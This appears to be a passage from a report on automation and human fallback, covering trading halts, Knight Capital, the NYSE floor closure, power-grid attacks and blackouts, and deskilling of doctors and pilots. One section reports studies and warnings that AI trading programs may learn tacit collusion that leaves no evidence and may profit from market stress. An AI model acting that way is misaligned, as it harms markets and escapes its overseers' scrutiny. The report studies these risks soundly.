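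The newest part of the US market will have no automatic pauses. Nasdaq, Arca and other exchanges were due to begin trading from 9 pm to 4 am on 6 December 2026, according to ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026). The exchanges submitted their plan for overnight price bands to the SEC in May, according to the SEC's *Notice of Filing of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026). FindKnowDo's *Exchanges Propose Price-Band Protections for Overnight Stock Trading* describes fixed limits 20 percent above and below the day's last prices, so a $25 stock could trade between $20 and $30. A stock's listing exchange could halt trading in it, but only for the rest of the night.

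Pauses may be less useful overnight because few people trade then, so an auction after five minutes might attract hardly any orders. MEMX, another exchange, polled its members for *Evolving Investor Protections for 24-Hour Trading* (2025) and found that 74 percent wanted price bands whenever markets are open, but it doubted that halts add much when the bands do not move. Overnight trading made up only 0.8 percent of volume in the second quarter of 2026. Still, a pause gives people time to notice a mistake, though fewer of them are at work at 3 am in New York.

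### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Price bands apply to each stock, regardless of who is trading it. But Knight Capital, a brokerage that handled about a tenth of US stock trading, lost over $460 million because its own faulty program placed orders in 154 stocks at once. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reconstructs what happened on 1 August 2012.

Knight's router, a program on eight servers, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The router still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter stopped Power Peg once a customer's order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved that counter elsewhere in the software and did not test whether Power Peg still worked without it.

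In July 2012 Knight installed new code for a trading programme that the NYSE was about to launch. It was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to seven servers and missed the eighth. Nobody checked the technician's work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth started Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it received no signal to stop. In 45 minutes it turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold $3.15 billion of other shares that it would have to buy back.

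The staff had several chances to prevent this or cut it short. From about 8:01 am, an internal system sent 97 e-mails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". The e-mails were not designed as alerts, and staff did not generally read such messages. At the opening, senior employees saw a huge position building in an account with a limit of $2 million, but the monitoring screen did not show the limits, lagged when trading was heavy, and could not stop orders. The account also collected trades from several sources, so nobody could quickly tell where these trades came from.

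Technicians then tried to repair the router while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which caused Power Peg to process orders on those servers as well. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

The $2 million limit would have been enough if it had been connected to the router. Unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million per second, so an automatic cut-off would have acted within the first second. No person could have reacted that fast, but staff with the authority to disconnect the router could still have prevented most of the loss. Spread evenly over the 45 minutes, the loss comes to about $10 million a minute, so disconnecting the router after five minutes might have kept it near $50 million.

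The exchanges accepted these as valid orders from a known member, just as a junction computer accepts a signed but false position report. The effect on prices was modest in some stocks, but in 37 the price moved by more than 10 percent while Knight accounted for over half the trading. A move of that size spread evenly over 45 minutes would not trigger even today's 5 percent bands.

The SEC had already adopted a rule requiring automatic limits on brokers' orders, the market access rule, in November 2010, and Knight's own review had concluded that the firm complied. The review mostly listed Knight's existing controls and confirmed that they worked. It did not cover what would happen if the router failed. A few months later, in October 2011, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk kept using test data after a weekend drill. Knight fixed that desk's system but did not look for similar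 weaknesses elsewhere.

Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the first under the market access rule, and had to hire an outside consultant to review its software and controls (SEC, 2013). In 2014 the SEC adopted stricter technology rules for exchanges and clearing houses. In 2023 it proposed extending them to the largest brokers, but it withdrew the proposal in June 2025.

### Closing the floor in March 2020

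On 23 March 2020 the NYSE closed its trading floor after people there tested positive for Covid-19, and trading became fully electronic. This is the closest thing to an experiment in which a large market removed people and kept running, but the removal was only partial. Floor brokers could not trade at all, while market makers kept the same duties and worked from other locations. The closure can therefore show what the brokers and face-to-face contact contributed, but not what would happen if nobody had to keep the market orderly.

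*Does Floor Trading Matter?* (Brogaard, Ringgenberg and Roesch, 2025) uses a method called difference-in-differences, because a simple comparison of prices before and after the floor closed would mostly measure the effect of the pandemic. The study measures how much trading in NYSE stocks changed when the floor closed and subtracts the change in similar stocks on Nasdaq, which has no floor. For example, if some measure worsened by 10 percent on the NYSE and by 6 percent on Nasdaq, the method would attribute 4 percentage points to the closure.

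Spreads widened and pricing errors grew. A pricing error is the gap between the price of a trade and an estimate of what the share was worth at that moment. University at Buffalo School of Management's *Not so fast, robots* (2023) puts the increase at 2 to 6 percent. If the typical error had been 1 cent a share, it would have risen to between 1.02 and 1.06 cents. An individual investor wouldn't notice the difference, but it adds up over billions of shares.

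The floor reopened in two steps. Some brokers returned on 26 May, behind plexiglass and in masks, and market makers, who had been working remotely, began to return in June. Brogaard and colleagues used the differences between the two partial reopenings to study why the floor mattered, and concluded that people who meet in person pass on valuable information that algorithms lack. Roesch gives a second reason, that clients can let a broker use some judgement about when and how to trade.

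The method depends on NYSE and Nasdaq stocks responding alike to everything except the closure. That is a demanding assumption for March 2020, because the NYSE lists many older industrial companies and Nasdaq many technology companies, and lockdowns affected them differently. The reopenings help, because an effect that appears when the floor closes and fades as people return is harder to attribute to the pandemic. But the economy also recovered gradually, which may account for some of the fading.

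Other researchers reached different conclusions. The Congressional Research Service, which advises US lawmakers, reviewed the early studies in July 2020 and described their findings as mixed. The exchange's own researchers found wider spreads during the closure and fewer shares on offer in the last half hour of the day. They compared the weeks of the market's collapse with those of its rebound, so they could not separate the effect of closing the floor from the effects of everything else that had changed.

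Hu and Murphy studied the closing auction, which sets the official price that many funds use, and found the opposite. The prices the NYSE publishes shortly before the auction became more accurate once the floor closed. Their later paper, *Vestigial Tails?* (2021), offers an explanation. NYSE floor brokers could submit orders for the auction later than anyone else, and a large late order can distort the closing price. Price changes in the auction were more likely to reverse afterwards on the NYSE than on Nasdaq, and evidence from the floor's closure suggests the late orders were the cause.

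Both sides may be partly right, since the floor brought together people who shared information and also gave them a privilege they could sell. An exchange could keep those people without the privilege. But the studies also disagree directly, because Roesch reports that the auctions got worse without the floor.

The NYSE has an interest in the answer because it competes with Nasdaq for company listings and the floor sets it apart. While the floor was closed, the NYSE called the floor model "the gold standard" and, in the same article, assured customers that the all-electronic version was serving them well. It also accused Nasdaq of "cherry picking data" by giving a handful of giant technology companies too much weight. Neither exchange's figures substitute for the independent studies.

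Even the most favourable of these results concerns only the everyday quality of prices. The floor was open during the flash crash of 6 May 2010 and did not prevent it. Its ability to help in an emergency depended on whether other exchanges would wait for it.

### Programs that learn not to compete

Trading programs can also cause harm without sudden price movements. Suppose two programs both calculate that a share is underpriced. The table gives hypothetical profits for the first program, depending on how heavily each one buys.

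| | Other program buys gently | Other program buys heavily |
|---|---|---|
| First program buys gently | 10 | 3 |
| First program buys heavily | 15 | 6 |

Heavy buying moves the price to its correct level quickly, which is good for the market but leaves less profit for the two programs. The incentives resemble those of the two cars that could lie about urgency. A program profits from buying heavily in a single round, but not if the other retaliates for at least two rounds. Programs that learn by trial and error may discover this, and both may settle on buying gently without exchanging messages, since each only needs to watch the price.

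This is *tacit collusion*, in which competitors hold back without ever agreeing to. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) found it in simulated markets. Some of the programs learned to punish a rival after an unexpected price movement, much as in the table. Others colluded because of a flaw in how they learned. If a program bought heavily and lost money through bad luck, it dropped the strategy too soon to learn that it was profitable on average. When all the programs had this flaw, they all traded cautiously and all earned more. The simulations show that fairly simple programs can collude in this way, but not how common it is in real markets, where competitors come and go and use different methods.

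People collude too, but they tend to leave evidence. When US authorities investigated Nasdaq dealers in the 1990s for keeping spreads wide, they had recordings of the dealers' telephone calls. AI agents that exchange unreadable messages leave something to decode, but programs that coordinate only by watching prices leave nothing except their trades. An investigator would have to show that those trades were less competitive than they should have been, but nobody knows the correct price in a live market.

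The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee raised this possibility in April 2025, warning that AI trading models might collude without their managers intending or knowing it, and might learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely. Existing halts could interrupt a sudden fall that such a model helped to cause. They do not protect against programs that hold back, because prices then move less than they should and never reach a band. In May 2026 the LULD Operating Committee reported that the daytime bands needed no recalibration, and the only emerging issue it took up was overnight trading.

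## Electricity grids and the ability to switch by hand

An electricity grid can't pause while people find out what went wrong, as an exchange can, because generation has to match consumption at every moment. Grid companies therefore leave the fastest actions to automatic devices and give people the tasks that allow minutes or hours. In December 2015, attackers in Ukraine used the remote controls of three power companies to cut off supply, and crews restored it by driving out and closing the switches by hand. However, control that depended on people was one of the weak points in the blackouts of 2003 in North America and 2025 in Spain and Portugal.

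### Who switches what, and how fast

High-voltage *transmission* lines carry power over long distances, and lower-voltage *distribution* lines deliver it to homes and businesses. The lines meet at substations, where breakers connect or disconnect them.

Some breakers have to open faster than a person could decide to open them. If a tree touches a line, the current can destroy equipment within seconds. A *protective relay* measures current and voltage at the substation and automatically opens the breaker in a fraction of a second.

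Frequency also changes too fast for people. A North American grid runs at 60 hertz, and its large generators all spin in step. When a power plant fails, the others make up the missing energy from their own rotation, which slows them down. At first the frequency falls by

60 × *p* / (2*H*) hertz per second,

where *p* is the missing share of generation and *H* is the number of seconds for which the spinning machines could supply full output from their stored energy alone. With 5 percent of generation missing and *H* at 4 seconds, the frequency falls by 0.375 hertz per second. If nothing responded, it would reach 59.5 hertz, a typical level for automatically disconnecting customers, in 1.3 seconds.

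A *governor* on each generator prevents this by raising output as the frequency drops. At a common setting, a fall of 0.1 hertz raises output by about 3 percent of the generator's capacity. In *Written Testimony* to the US Senate, Thomas Galloway (2018), head of an association of transmission companies, explained that wind and solar power are replacing plants that have large rotating machines, so the frequency can change more quickly and governors have less time to respond. If *H* were 2 seconds instead of 4, the fall to 59.5 hertz would take about 0.7 seconds.

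Operators in a control room handle slower tasks through a remote-control system called SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), which shows them the state of the grid and lets them open and close distant breakers. They also decide when a supply shortage requires cutting off some customers. MRO's *Managing Periods of Bulk Power System Instability (Part 2)* describes this procedure. If remote control fails, a crew can go to the substation and operate the equipment there.

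| Who or what acts | Typical time | What has to be working |
|---|---|---|
| Protective relay | Fraction of a second | Local instruments and a battery |
| Governor | Seconds | The generator's own controls |
| Automatic scheme covering a wide area | Fraction of a second to seconds | Long-distance data links |
| Control-room operator | Minutes | SCADA, data links and accurate displays |
| Crew at a substation | An hour or more | Roads, voice contact and equipment that works by hand |

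The wide-area schemes in the third row may, for example, disconnect generators in one state as soon as a major line fails in another. Newer versions use measurements from the whole system to detect instability early and respond in several places at once, according to PAC World's *Centralized Protection Protection*. This is full machine coordination, and it has let companies run the grid with less spare capacity.

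Guttromson, Donnelly and Trudnowski (2018) examined that trade-off for Sandia National Laboratories in *Widespread Loss of Communications in Grid Systems*. Public opposition and regulatory changes had limited new transmission lines in the US, so companies used communications and control systems to send more power through existing ones. This made electricity cheaper and, in normal operation, more reliable, but it left smaller stability margins that people or machines must actively manage.

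The Sandia study simulated the western North American grid after a total loss of communications. Governors and relays kept working, but no one could coordinate how much each plant generated. Each plant's output drifted by up to 15 percent from its planned level while total generation stayed the same. Some of the main lines overloaded, raising the risk of a cascade, in which each failure overloads what remains and causes the next. A second simulation also removed an automatic scheme protecting the lines between Oregon and California, and the drift made the consequences of losing it worse. The study concluded that a grid could run without communications but would have to deliver less power.

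### The attack of 23 December 2015

The fullest public reconstruction of the Ukrainian attack is *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016). E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's centre for sharing threat information, produced it with specialists from the SANS Institute, a security training company.

The attackers got in months earlier by e-mailing infected Word and Excel files. They stole passwords and used them to move from the companies' office computers to the control networks, where a password alone seems to have been enough to log in. They then had more than six months to learn how three different control systems worked.

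Shortly after 3:30 pm on 23 December, the attackers began opening breakers through the operators' own screens, hitting three regional distribution companies within half an hour. *Inside the Ukrainian hack that put U.S. grid on high alert* (Sobczak and Behr, 2016) describes staff watching cursors move across their workstations as one substation after another went dark. About 225,000 customers lost power.

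Most of the other steps made recovery harder.

| What the attackers did | What the companies lost |
|---|---|
| Changed passwords on the workstations | The operators' access to their own controls |
| Overwrote the software in devices that pass commands to substation equipment | Remote switching, even if the workstations came back |
| Wiped computers with a program called KillDisk | Displays of the grid's condition, and some logs |
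| Reprogrammed a backup power supply at one company | Power for its own computers during the outage |
| Flooded a call centre with thousands of calls | Reports from customers, who could not get through |

One company alone reported 30 substations disconnected, but the published total for all three companies was at least 27. E-ISAC thought the published total was probably too low.

The companies sent out crews, who knew where to go and closed the open breakers. One company reported that its substations were back after three hours, and E&E News reported that crews had restored power everywhere by hand within six. The substations still had Soviet-era manual controls, which worked without the damaged devices, the passwords or the wiped computers. Unlike the signallers' screen on the Cambrian lines, this fallback shared very little with the system that had failed.

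The attackers had chosen companies with a good deal of automation. E-ISAC noted that this made them attractive targets, because attackers could open breakers at many substations remotely. The companies had added remote control but kept the manual equipment.

Restoring power was also fairly easy compared with other blackouts. The attack hit local distribution, but the transmission grid feeding it stayed live, so crews had to reconnect substations but not restart power plants. The weather was unusually mild. E-ISAC rated the effect on Ukraine's overall power system as low because few of the country's customers lost power, and only for hours.

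The companies took much longer to return to normal operation because they could not be sure that the attackers had left their networks. They spent months in what Sobczak and Behr call "manual mode". A manual fallback therefore has to last as long as people distrust the main system, which may be far longer than the outage.

Limits on what one party can do, another of the five functions in the traffic light example, were largely missing. E-ISAC recommended that each workstation control only part of a company's territory, such as the eastern breakers but not the western ones, and that the software require confirmation before switching. These limits would have reduced the damage an intruder could do from one workstation, though E-ISAC warned that an attacker might bypass them by sending commands directly to the equipment.

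### Would a more automated utility recover more slowly?

According to many accounts of the attack, a US utility would have taken longer to recover because it has less manual equipment. The clearest official version of this claim is in the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' *Securing Energy Infrastructure Act* (2019), a report recommending a bill. The committee wrote that the attack could well have been worse had Ukraine not relied on manual technology more than most American utilities did. This is the committee's judgement, and it cited no count of manual switches or comparison of recovery times.

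No cyberattack has tested North American grid operators' ability to switch by hand. Ball (2025), in testimony to Congress about E-ISAC's work, said that no customer in North America had yet lost power because of a cyberattack.

The best available evidence is a study by staff of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees interstate transmission, and NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid. FERC (2017) asked eight companies how they would restart the grid after a widespread blackout if SCADA were also unavailable. All eight said they could restart it without SCADA, but that it would take longer and need more people.

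Their answers show what would take the extra time. Staff at substations would read the instruments and report by telephone or radio. In the control room, "pinners" would mark the state of each line with coloured pins on a paper diagram. Some companies would call in line maintenance and construction staff to read instruments, and one was adding refresher training for them. The plants that restart the grid after a total blackout did not need SCADA to start up.

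Several of these plans depended on things that a blackout also disrupts. The companies expected overloaded mobile networks and traffic jams on the way to substations, and some doubted that satellite telephones would have enough capacity. Hotels for the crews might have no power. One company pointed out that fuel for backup generators is useless if the delivery trucks are stuck behind electric garage doors.

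Without a battery or generator, a substation's relays stop working and reconnecting it becomes dangerous, so crews need to reach it before its backup power runs out. The eight companies' substations typically had at least eight hours of backup power, but all the companies expected that a full restoration might take more than a day. If each crew needs an hour per substation, including driving, ten crews could visit 30 substations in three hours, but only 80 in eight. Visiting 300 would take them 30 hours, and visiting them all within eight hours would take 38 crews. Some of the companies had installed permanent generators at the substations they would need first, and crews can make a battery last longer by switching off nonessential equipment.

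FERC's findings support the claim that losing SCADA slows recovery, but they don't show that American companies would be slower than Ukrainian ones. The study covered restoring the high-voltage grid after a general blackout, a much harder job than the one in Ukraine, and did not look at local distribution companies. It relied on interviews and documents and did not stage a restoration. FERC also picked volunteers with a good reputation and experience of emergencies, so less well-prepared companies might do worse.

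### The law and the "spare tire"

Some American engineers wanted to bring back older equipment. E&E News quotes a paper by Michael Assante, Tim Roxey and Andy Bochman that recalls "Fred", who slept at a substation with his dog and changed a setting whenever somebody told him to. They argued that the most important parts of the grid might again need a few people like him, or backup controls that nobody can reach from outside.

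A bill introduced in 2016 took up the idea and would have paid national laboratories to test whether "analog and nondigital" controls could withstand remote attacks. Congress passed a version in December 2019 as part of a defence law. According to the Department of Energy's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2020 (NDAA)*, the enacted version required a national engineering strategy and a two-year pilot at the laboratories to find new kinds of vulnerability and evaluate ways to isolate and defend control systems. The Senate committee's version had authorised $10 million for the pilot and $1.5 million for a working group and its reports.

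The pilot's published results are mostly about making digital equipment safer. The Department of Energy's *CESER’s Securing Energy Infrastructure Executive Task Force (SEI ETF) Shares Jointly-Developed Work* (2022) reports that the standards body ISA and a widely used catalogue of software and hardware weaknesses, run by the research organisation MITRE, were incorporating parts of the work. The strategy appeared the same month and, according to ExecutiveGov, has five pillars: awareness, education, development, current infrastructure and future infrastructure. It promotes *cyber-informed engineering*, which means designing equipment from the start so that an intruder can do only limited harm, for example by including a physical limit that no command can override. This approach could preserve the purpose of a manual switch in new equipment, but it is quite different from testing existing manual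 switches.

The industry worked more directly on running the grid by hand. After the attack and a large exercise in late 2015, a council of utility executives asked Galloway's association, the North American Transmission Forum (NATF), what companies could do if they lost both their main and backup control systems. Aaronson (2019), in *Statement of Scott I. Aaronson*, calls the results Supplemental Operating Strategies and says the aim was to plan and practise them before an emergency. They include splitting the grid into separate sections so that a failure cannot spread, and keeping equipment from reconnecting automatically.

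NATF's *Bulk Electric Systems Operations absent Energy Management System* (2017) compares running the grid without an energy management system to driving on a spare tire. The association assumed that control systems would be out in several regions for several days, listed 11 capabilities operators would need, and asked companies to rank them. Companies ranked voice contact with other organisations first and voice contact within their own company second, ahead of any means of controlling lines or generators. The "human remote terminal unit", a person who stands at a substation and does the job of the failed device, came seventh.

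NATF acknowledged that people with trucks and telephones could not run the grid as efficiently or reliably as the usual systems do, or keep running it that way indefinitely. The same staff would also have to repair whatever had failed, and companies' written procedures might not cover such a long emergency.

Some companies have since rehearsed losing their control systems. Galloway describes an October 2018 exercise in which Southern California Edison assumed it had lost its control systems and normal communications were failing during a combined cyber and physical attack. Drills like this can expose missing plans and telephone numbers, but they seldom involve shutting down real control systems for days.

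The work also got a nickname from MacGyver, a television hero who improvises his way out of trouble. Kauffman, in *The ‘MacGyver Project’*, reports Aaronson's recent argument for keeping "pistol grip handles", the mechanical switches that a person at a substation uses to open or close a circuit. Aaronson added a reason that applies to attacks but not to storms. An intelligent attacker may falsify data, so that operators stop trusting their sensors, but someone standing next to the breaker can see whether it is open or closed.

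### What manual control costs

Marty Edwards, who directed the US government's emergency team for industrial control systems, told E&E News that manual control is easier for a company with staff in one small region than for one spread across several states. Staffing one post around the clock takes 168 hours of work a week, or slightly more than four people working 40 hours each. Keeping one person on duty at each of 500 substations would therefore take about 2,100 people. Companies can keep crews on call instead, which costs far less, but the crews then have to travel to the substations. They also need practice, since skills fade when people rarely use them.

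Money spent on old equipment might do more good elsewhere. Cris Thomas, a strategist at a network security company, told E&E News that pursuing manual control at the expense of cyberdefence would be "a step backward", and preferred better patches and safer code. Eric Spiegel, then head of Siemens USA, argued that a smarter grid would help prevent blackouts, though he conceded that it gives attackers more ways in. Siemens sells the equipment for smarter grids, but his point about blackouts is reasonable, because storms cause far more outages than attackers do. According to Galloway, 80,000 automatic devices, stronger lines and other improvements helped a Florida utility cut the average outage after a hurricane from 5.4 days to 2.3.

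These objections apply to running the grid by hand every day, which hardly anyone proposes. Guttromson and colleagues considered a grid that needs no communications unfeasible, because it would carry much less power and need many more lines. They recommended keeping communications and preparing to operate without them when necessary. For instance, control centres would regularly send every plant an emergency schedule, so that each would know how much to generate if contact broke off. A schedule costs far less than a transmission line and doesn't slow normal operation.

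### Fourteen August 2003

Manual control is useful only if operators know that they need it. On 14 August 2003, operators at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, had the authority and equipment to prevent a blackout, but for much of the afternoon they did not know that anything was wrong. The times below come from the joint US–Canadian task force that investigated the blackout.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
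| 2:14 pm | FirstEnergy's alarm software stops working, without any warning |
| 2:41 and 2:54 pm | The computer running it fails, and then so does the backup |
| 3:05 pm | A high-voltage line sags into a tree and disconnects |
| 3:32 pm | A second line does the same |
| 3:41 pm | A third line disconnects |
| About 3:42 pm | An operator concludes that the computer system is not working properly |
| 4:06 pm | A relay disconnects a fourth, heavily overloaded line |
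| 4:10 to 4:13 pm | The failure spreads across the north-eastern US and Ontario |

The alarms normally sounded when a line failed, so silence meant that all was well. After the alarm software stopped, the operators could no longer tell from the silence whether a line had failed. Technicians restarted the failed computers but did not check with the operators that the alarms were working again. When neighbouring companies telephoned about trouble on the lines, the operators trusted their screens over the callers.

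A control room is safer if it treats silence from its alarm system as a sign of danger, as with a silent car at a reservation junction. The alarm system could send a test signal every minute, and a separate bell could sound if one fails to arrive.

People had enough time to act, because the fourth line failed an hour after the first. The task force estimated that cutting off 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the fourth line failed could have prevented the cascade. This would have meant deliberately blacking out many customers, a hard decision even with accurate information. Estimates of how many people eventually lost power range from 40 to 50 million.

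Automatic devices then spread the failure. The relay on the fourth line, a type designed as a backup, responded to a heavy overload as if it were a distant short circuit. In 2018, Guttromson and colleagues still listed such relays as a possible cause of cascades and suggested that operators consider disabling their backup setting after a loss of communications. Relays also protect equipment by disconnecting it before it burns. Galloway notes that the 2003 blackout damaged little equipment, and companies restored most of the system within a few days.

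### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

Operators in Spain and Portugal could see what was happening but ran out of time. Mainland Spain and Portugal lost power shortly after 12:33 pm. An expert panel set up by ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, traced the collapse to voltage that rose too high.

Lightly loaded transmission lines raise voltage. Operators can lower it by connecting *shunt reactors*, large coils at substations. Power plants can also lower it by absorbing *reactive power*, the part of the electrical flow that moves back and forth without doing useful work and that strongly affects voltage.

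Spanish control-room staff switched the reactors manually by remote control that day, so each step waited for a person to assess the voltage and choose what to connect. Many wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to the electricity they generated, regardless of the voltage, so when they reduced their output, they absorbed less and the voltage rose further. The Spanish government's inquiry found that several conventional plants had also absorbed less than the rules required, though the plants' owners disputed this.

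In the half hour before the collapse, the operators had been busy with another problem, as power had begun to swing back and forth across the European grid. They calmed the swings by reconnecting lines and reducing exports to France, among other measures, but these steps also tended to raise the voltage.

At 12:32:57, plants started disconnecting automatically to protect themselves from high voltage. Each disconnection removed equipment that had been holding the voltage down, so it rose again and more plants disconnected. The grid collapsed 27 seconds after the disconnections began. No operator could have stopped the process at that stage, let alone a crew sent out to switch equipment by hand.

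The panel's final report, published in 2026, attributes the blackout to a combination of factors, including the swings, gaps in voltage control and the rapid disconnection of plants, so manual switching was not the only cause. Automatic switching of the reactors, or plants that responded to the voltage by themselves, might have gained time. But automatic protection also drove the final collapse. In June 2025, Spain's regulator approved rules that let renewable plants take part in voltage control, which adds automation where people had been too slow.

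People were essential again once the power was off. Operators restarted hydroelectric plants, brought in electricity from France and Morocco, and joined the live sections. Portugal's transmission grid was back soon after midnight and Spain's at about four in the morning. Hand switching and human judgement suit this work well, since a hasty mistake can black out the grid a second time. FERC's eight companies said that after a blackout caused by a cyberattack, they might keep restored sections separate until they were sure the danger had passed.

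### AI in the control room by 2026

Most of the automation described so far follows rules that engineers wrote and tested in advance. Utilities are now adding AI, though mainly for analysis. In *Securing the Modern Grid*, a report from Idaho National Laboratory, Culler, Stolworthy and colleagues (2025) list "AI-powered analytics systems" among the technologies that US public programmes are helping utilities to install. They warn that digital equipment with permanent remote access could let an attacker change settings or feed false data into grid operations.

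In 2025 California's grid operator planned to test generative AI that searches reports of equipment outages, a job engineers had been doing by hand. If such a tool fails, the engineers can go back to reading the reports, as long as they still have time and staff. There is little public evidence that utilities let AI open or close transmission breakers without an operator's approval.

An April 2026 brochure from ESCC, the council of industry executives that had asked for the spare-tire plans, describes the grid as increasingly automated. It says AI brings both "novel and unknown challenges" and the potential for much greater capabilities, but gives no figures on how many control rooms use AI or what they use it for.

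An AI system that only advises operators could still recreate the conditions of the 2003 blackout. Suppose it sorts thousands of alarms and shows the operator the ten it ranks as most important. This would help on a busy day, since nobody can read thousands of alarms. But if it wrongly left out a failed line, the operator would see no alarm for it, just as FirstEnergy's staff saw none. A test signal would show that the software was running, but not that it had chosen the right ten. To check the selection, the operator would need another source, such as the unsorted list, a call from a neighbouring company or a person at the substation.

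## Why manual procedures stop working when they are rarely used

Crews in Ukraine could restore power by hand because the old switches still worked and the crews knew how to use them. A manual procedure can fail even when the equipment is still there. People who rarely carry out the procedure lose the skill, and practice helps with this. The system can also grow until the people on duty cannot keep up however skilled they are, so practice does very little to solve that problem.

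### The hardest cases and the least practice

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of skill loss in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. A designer who considers operators unreliable automates as much as possible. The operators keep the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, and they must also monitor the automatic system and take over when it fails.

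Taking over from an automated system requires practice that operators no longer get. Experienced operators change a plant's output smoothly with a few adjustments. Inexperienced operators overshoot and correct, so the output swings around the target. Bainbridge argues that an expert who has only watched for a long time may have become inexperienced again. Such an operator also finds it hard to tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the plant or from a clumsy adjustment. This loss of skill matters because people usually take over when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual.

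Operators who take over manually also need to know what the plant is doing at that moment. Operators who ran plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but someone who has to step in suddenly has no time to do this. Constant monitoring does not solve the problem, because people cannot pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. Keeping a log does not solve it either, because they can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

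Bainbridge also reported a concern that the first supervisors of automated plants were former manual operators, whose successors would never learn the same skills. A manual fallback might therefore work well for years after automation and then weaken as those operators retire. The paper draws on earlier studies of operators but does not measure how quickly skills fade.

### Doctors who worked with AI and then without it

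The best-known recent measurement comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. It compares examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those done without AI in the three months after.

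The share of examinations that found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The fall is unlikely to be due to chance, since its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

But other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 between two periods of about the same length. Busier doctors may look less carefully, and the researchers had no data on how long each examination took. They adjusted for patients' age and sex, but the patients may have differed in other ways.

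In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. They counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so the rates in the table can be compared within each country but not between the two.

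| Percent of examinations with a finding | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after its introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced doctors | 28.4 | 25.3 | 22.4 |
| Norway, 6 experienced doctors | 28.3 | 26.7 | 27.2 |
| Norway, 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9 | 39.5 | 36.3 |

In Poland, even with AI, doctors found less in examinations than they had before it was introduced, although earlier trials had reported a gain of about 8 percentage points from AI. A change in the patients or the working conditions could explain this. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that the trials overstated the benefit because using AI had already made the doctors worse at working without it.

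The Norwegian study found no significant change after the AI was removed, but the margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall to roughly 23 percent, almost as large as the one in the Polish study.

The two studies also tested different situations, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days and the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may wear off after people stop using AI. If so, it probably reflects a habit of relying on the machine more than a loss of ability. That would be good news for doctors, but less so for a manual fallback. People who take over from a failed automatic system are more like the Polish doctors, since they were relying on it minutes earlier, and even a temporary decline in their performance could cause harm before they recover.

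*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss in only one study, the Polish one.

### What airline pilots forget

Casner, Geven and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and switched off different parts of the automation for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). The pilots' ability to read instruments and control the aircraft by hand was mostly intact, although only two said they ever practised with all the aids off.

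The pilots had more trouble with the mental work. None of them practised navigating by radio beacons, the method that flight computers had replaced. When they had to use it, they strayed from 5 of 32 assigned altitudes, by an average of almost 4,700 feet. They also had difficulty recognising failed instruments after the researchers secretly disabled the warnings.

Roughly every two minutes, the researchers asked the pilots what they were thinking about. With the autopilot on, the pilots were thinking about something other than the flight 20 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent when they flew by hand without guidance. Their performance on the mental tasks was associated with how much their minds wandered while the automation was on. Casner and colleagues conclude that pilots may keep these skills if they actively supervise the automation. But the study had no earlier scores for these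 pilots and no comparison group that had flown without automation, so some of the tasks may always have been hard.

Other results on flying by hand are less reassuring. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hörmann had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly a landing approach manually. Recent practice predicted their precision better than total flying experience did. This need not contradict the 747 study, which counted only errors large enough to matter in operation, because pilots may become less precise and still stay within safe limits. Long-haul pilots make few flights a month and also use automation heavily, so comparing them with short-haul pilots cannot separate the effects of the two.

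Gillen (2010), in *Diminishing Skills?*, found that 30 airline pilots performed below the standard for an airline pilot's certificate when they flew basic manoeuvres without automation. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) mentions an analysis at one large airline in which 30 percent of pilots made excessive, repeated rudder movements after disconnecting the autopilot. These movements resemble the swings Bainbridge described, but neither result shows that lack of practice caused the poor flying.

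People can also forget how to use the automation itself. *Cognitive Skill Degradation* (Lubold, Finseth and colleagues, 2024), a study for the US aviation regulator, compared pilots who flew regularly with pilots who had been away for 6 to 12 or 12 to 24 months. Knowledge of how the flight computer and autopilot work together seemed to fade more than other knowledge. The ability to gather and combine information declined more than the ability to plan. These findings are preliminary because each group had only eight pilots. The researchers also concluded that time away was not the only cause of the decline.

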